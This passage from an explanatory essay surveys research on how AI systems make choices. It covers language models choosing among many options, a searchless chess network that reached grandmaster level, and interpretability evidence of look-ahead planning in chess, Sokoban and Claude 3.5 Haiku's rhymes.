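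These problems are easy in the complexity theorist's sense, since a program that could score each option separately would need only 160 scores to find the best. The models' limits are more like those of the volunteers who packed knapsacks. When Lin and colleagues had a model choose within small groups and then compare the winners, its accuracy with 160 options rose by roughly 20 percentage points. To predict the model's choice from a long menu, an observer who had learned its preferences from pairs of options would therefore also need to know how it worked through the menu.

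Even a third option can matter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose among investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked investments consistently and avoided those that were clearly worse than another. Yet adding a clearly worse investment to the menu could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. This affected its actual choice only when it was nearly indifferent. (Economists say that such a model violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.)

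None of these experiments used problems like Camara's, with dozens of correlated gambles to combine. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) asks whether models fit expected utility less well as menus grow, but leaves the question to an experiment designed for it. That experiment would need careful design because bigger tests can be easier to pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that if we observe a fixed number of shopping trips and keep adding goods, the standard test of consistent purchases soon rules out almost nothing. Passing the test with 1,000 goods might therefore be weaker evidence of a model's consistency than passing it with two.

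### Choosing a chess move without searching

Chess is useful for studying how a system finds good options, because we know the exact answers for some positions. Computers have worked backward from checkmate through every position with seven or fewer pieces and recorded the result of best play. A program with these endgame tables plays those positions perfectly by looking them up. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and nobody can search every line from there, so traditional programs search as far as they can and then estimate who is winning.

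In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess system that doesn't search during the game. They took ten million games, used Stockfish, a leading program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained a network to predict those estimates. In each position, their system played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

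If a win has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, the chance of winning is an expected utility. So this system compares expected utilities and picks the largest, though it has only a few dozen moves to compare. The hard part is estimating the value of each move, which the network learned to do from Stockfish's earlier searches. Those estimates can be wrong, so the move it rates highest may be a losing one. When it was winning easily, it rated nearly every move close to 100% and sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing the game.

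"Computing the maximum" can therefore mean finding the highest of the system's own estimates or finding the move that is actually best. Hardness results don't prevent a system from doing the first when it has only a few options to compare.

### Signs of search inside a network

A network that runs no search program may still have learned to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a top chess program. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. A simple program trained to read the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

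Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information, since information can be readable from a network's activity without affecting its choices. They altered the activity at different squares of the board. Altering it at the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on the move the network chose next, which is good evidence that it used information about those moves to choose.

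*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, so evidence of look-ahead in puzzles doesn't show that the network looks ahead on every move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning in a system that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Because the player cannot pull, one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The system learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure or a built-in model of what its moves would do. Bush and colleagues located plans in its internal activity, watched them form, and showed that changing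 a plan changed what the system did. The system's planning method resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time.

In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved a result which implies that Sokoban is NP-hard when levels can be any size. This system has still learned to plan well enough for the levels it usually meets. Its planning also falls short of an expected-utility calculation, because to solve a level it only has to find a route that works, without weighing probabilities or showing that no better route exists.

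Language models show some evidence of planning too. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had already represented possible words to end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model planned a few words ahead, but the experiment gives no evidence that it compared the expected utilities of different poems.

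Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict a language model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This information might guide the model's choices or only accompany them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to separate the possible causes of bad choices by having gpt-oss-20b move around a simple grid where the best moves are known. A bad move could come from a wrong belief about the situation, an unsuitable preference, or a failure to act on sound beliefs and preferences, and the cause can't be identified from the move alone.

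### Predicting behavior in unfamiliar situations

Suppose three chess programs play every seven-piece ending perfectly. One looks up the moves, one has learned to predict them, and one searches for them. Their choices in these endings are identical and fit the same utility function. If we add an eighth piece, the first program has no move to look up. The second will probably do well if the position resembles those it learned from. The third may start slowly, but it will usually improve with more time.

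We can sometimes discover such differences without looking inside a system by changing its computing time, since extra time would not help a lookup table. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban player began to benefit from extra time at the stage of training when its plans appeared. For language models, Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and made errors slightly less incoherent in most of the models they tested.

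Knowing that a system searches can help us predict how it will behave in a new situation, but we also need to know when it acts on the results. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of a chess network, argues that what the network has learned about which moves are usually good can override its look-ahead. Someone who found the right continuation in the network's internal activity might therefore wrongly expect the network to play it.
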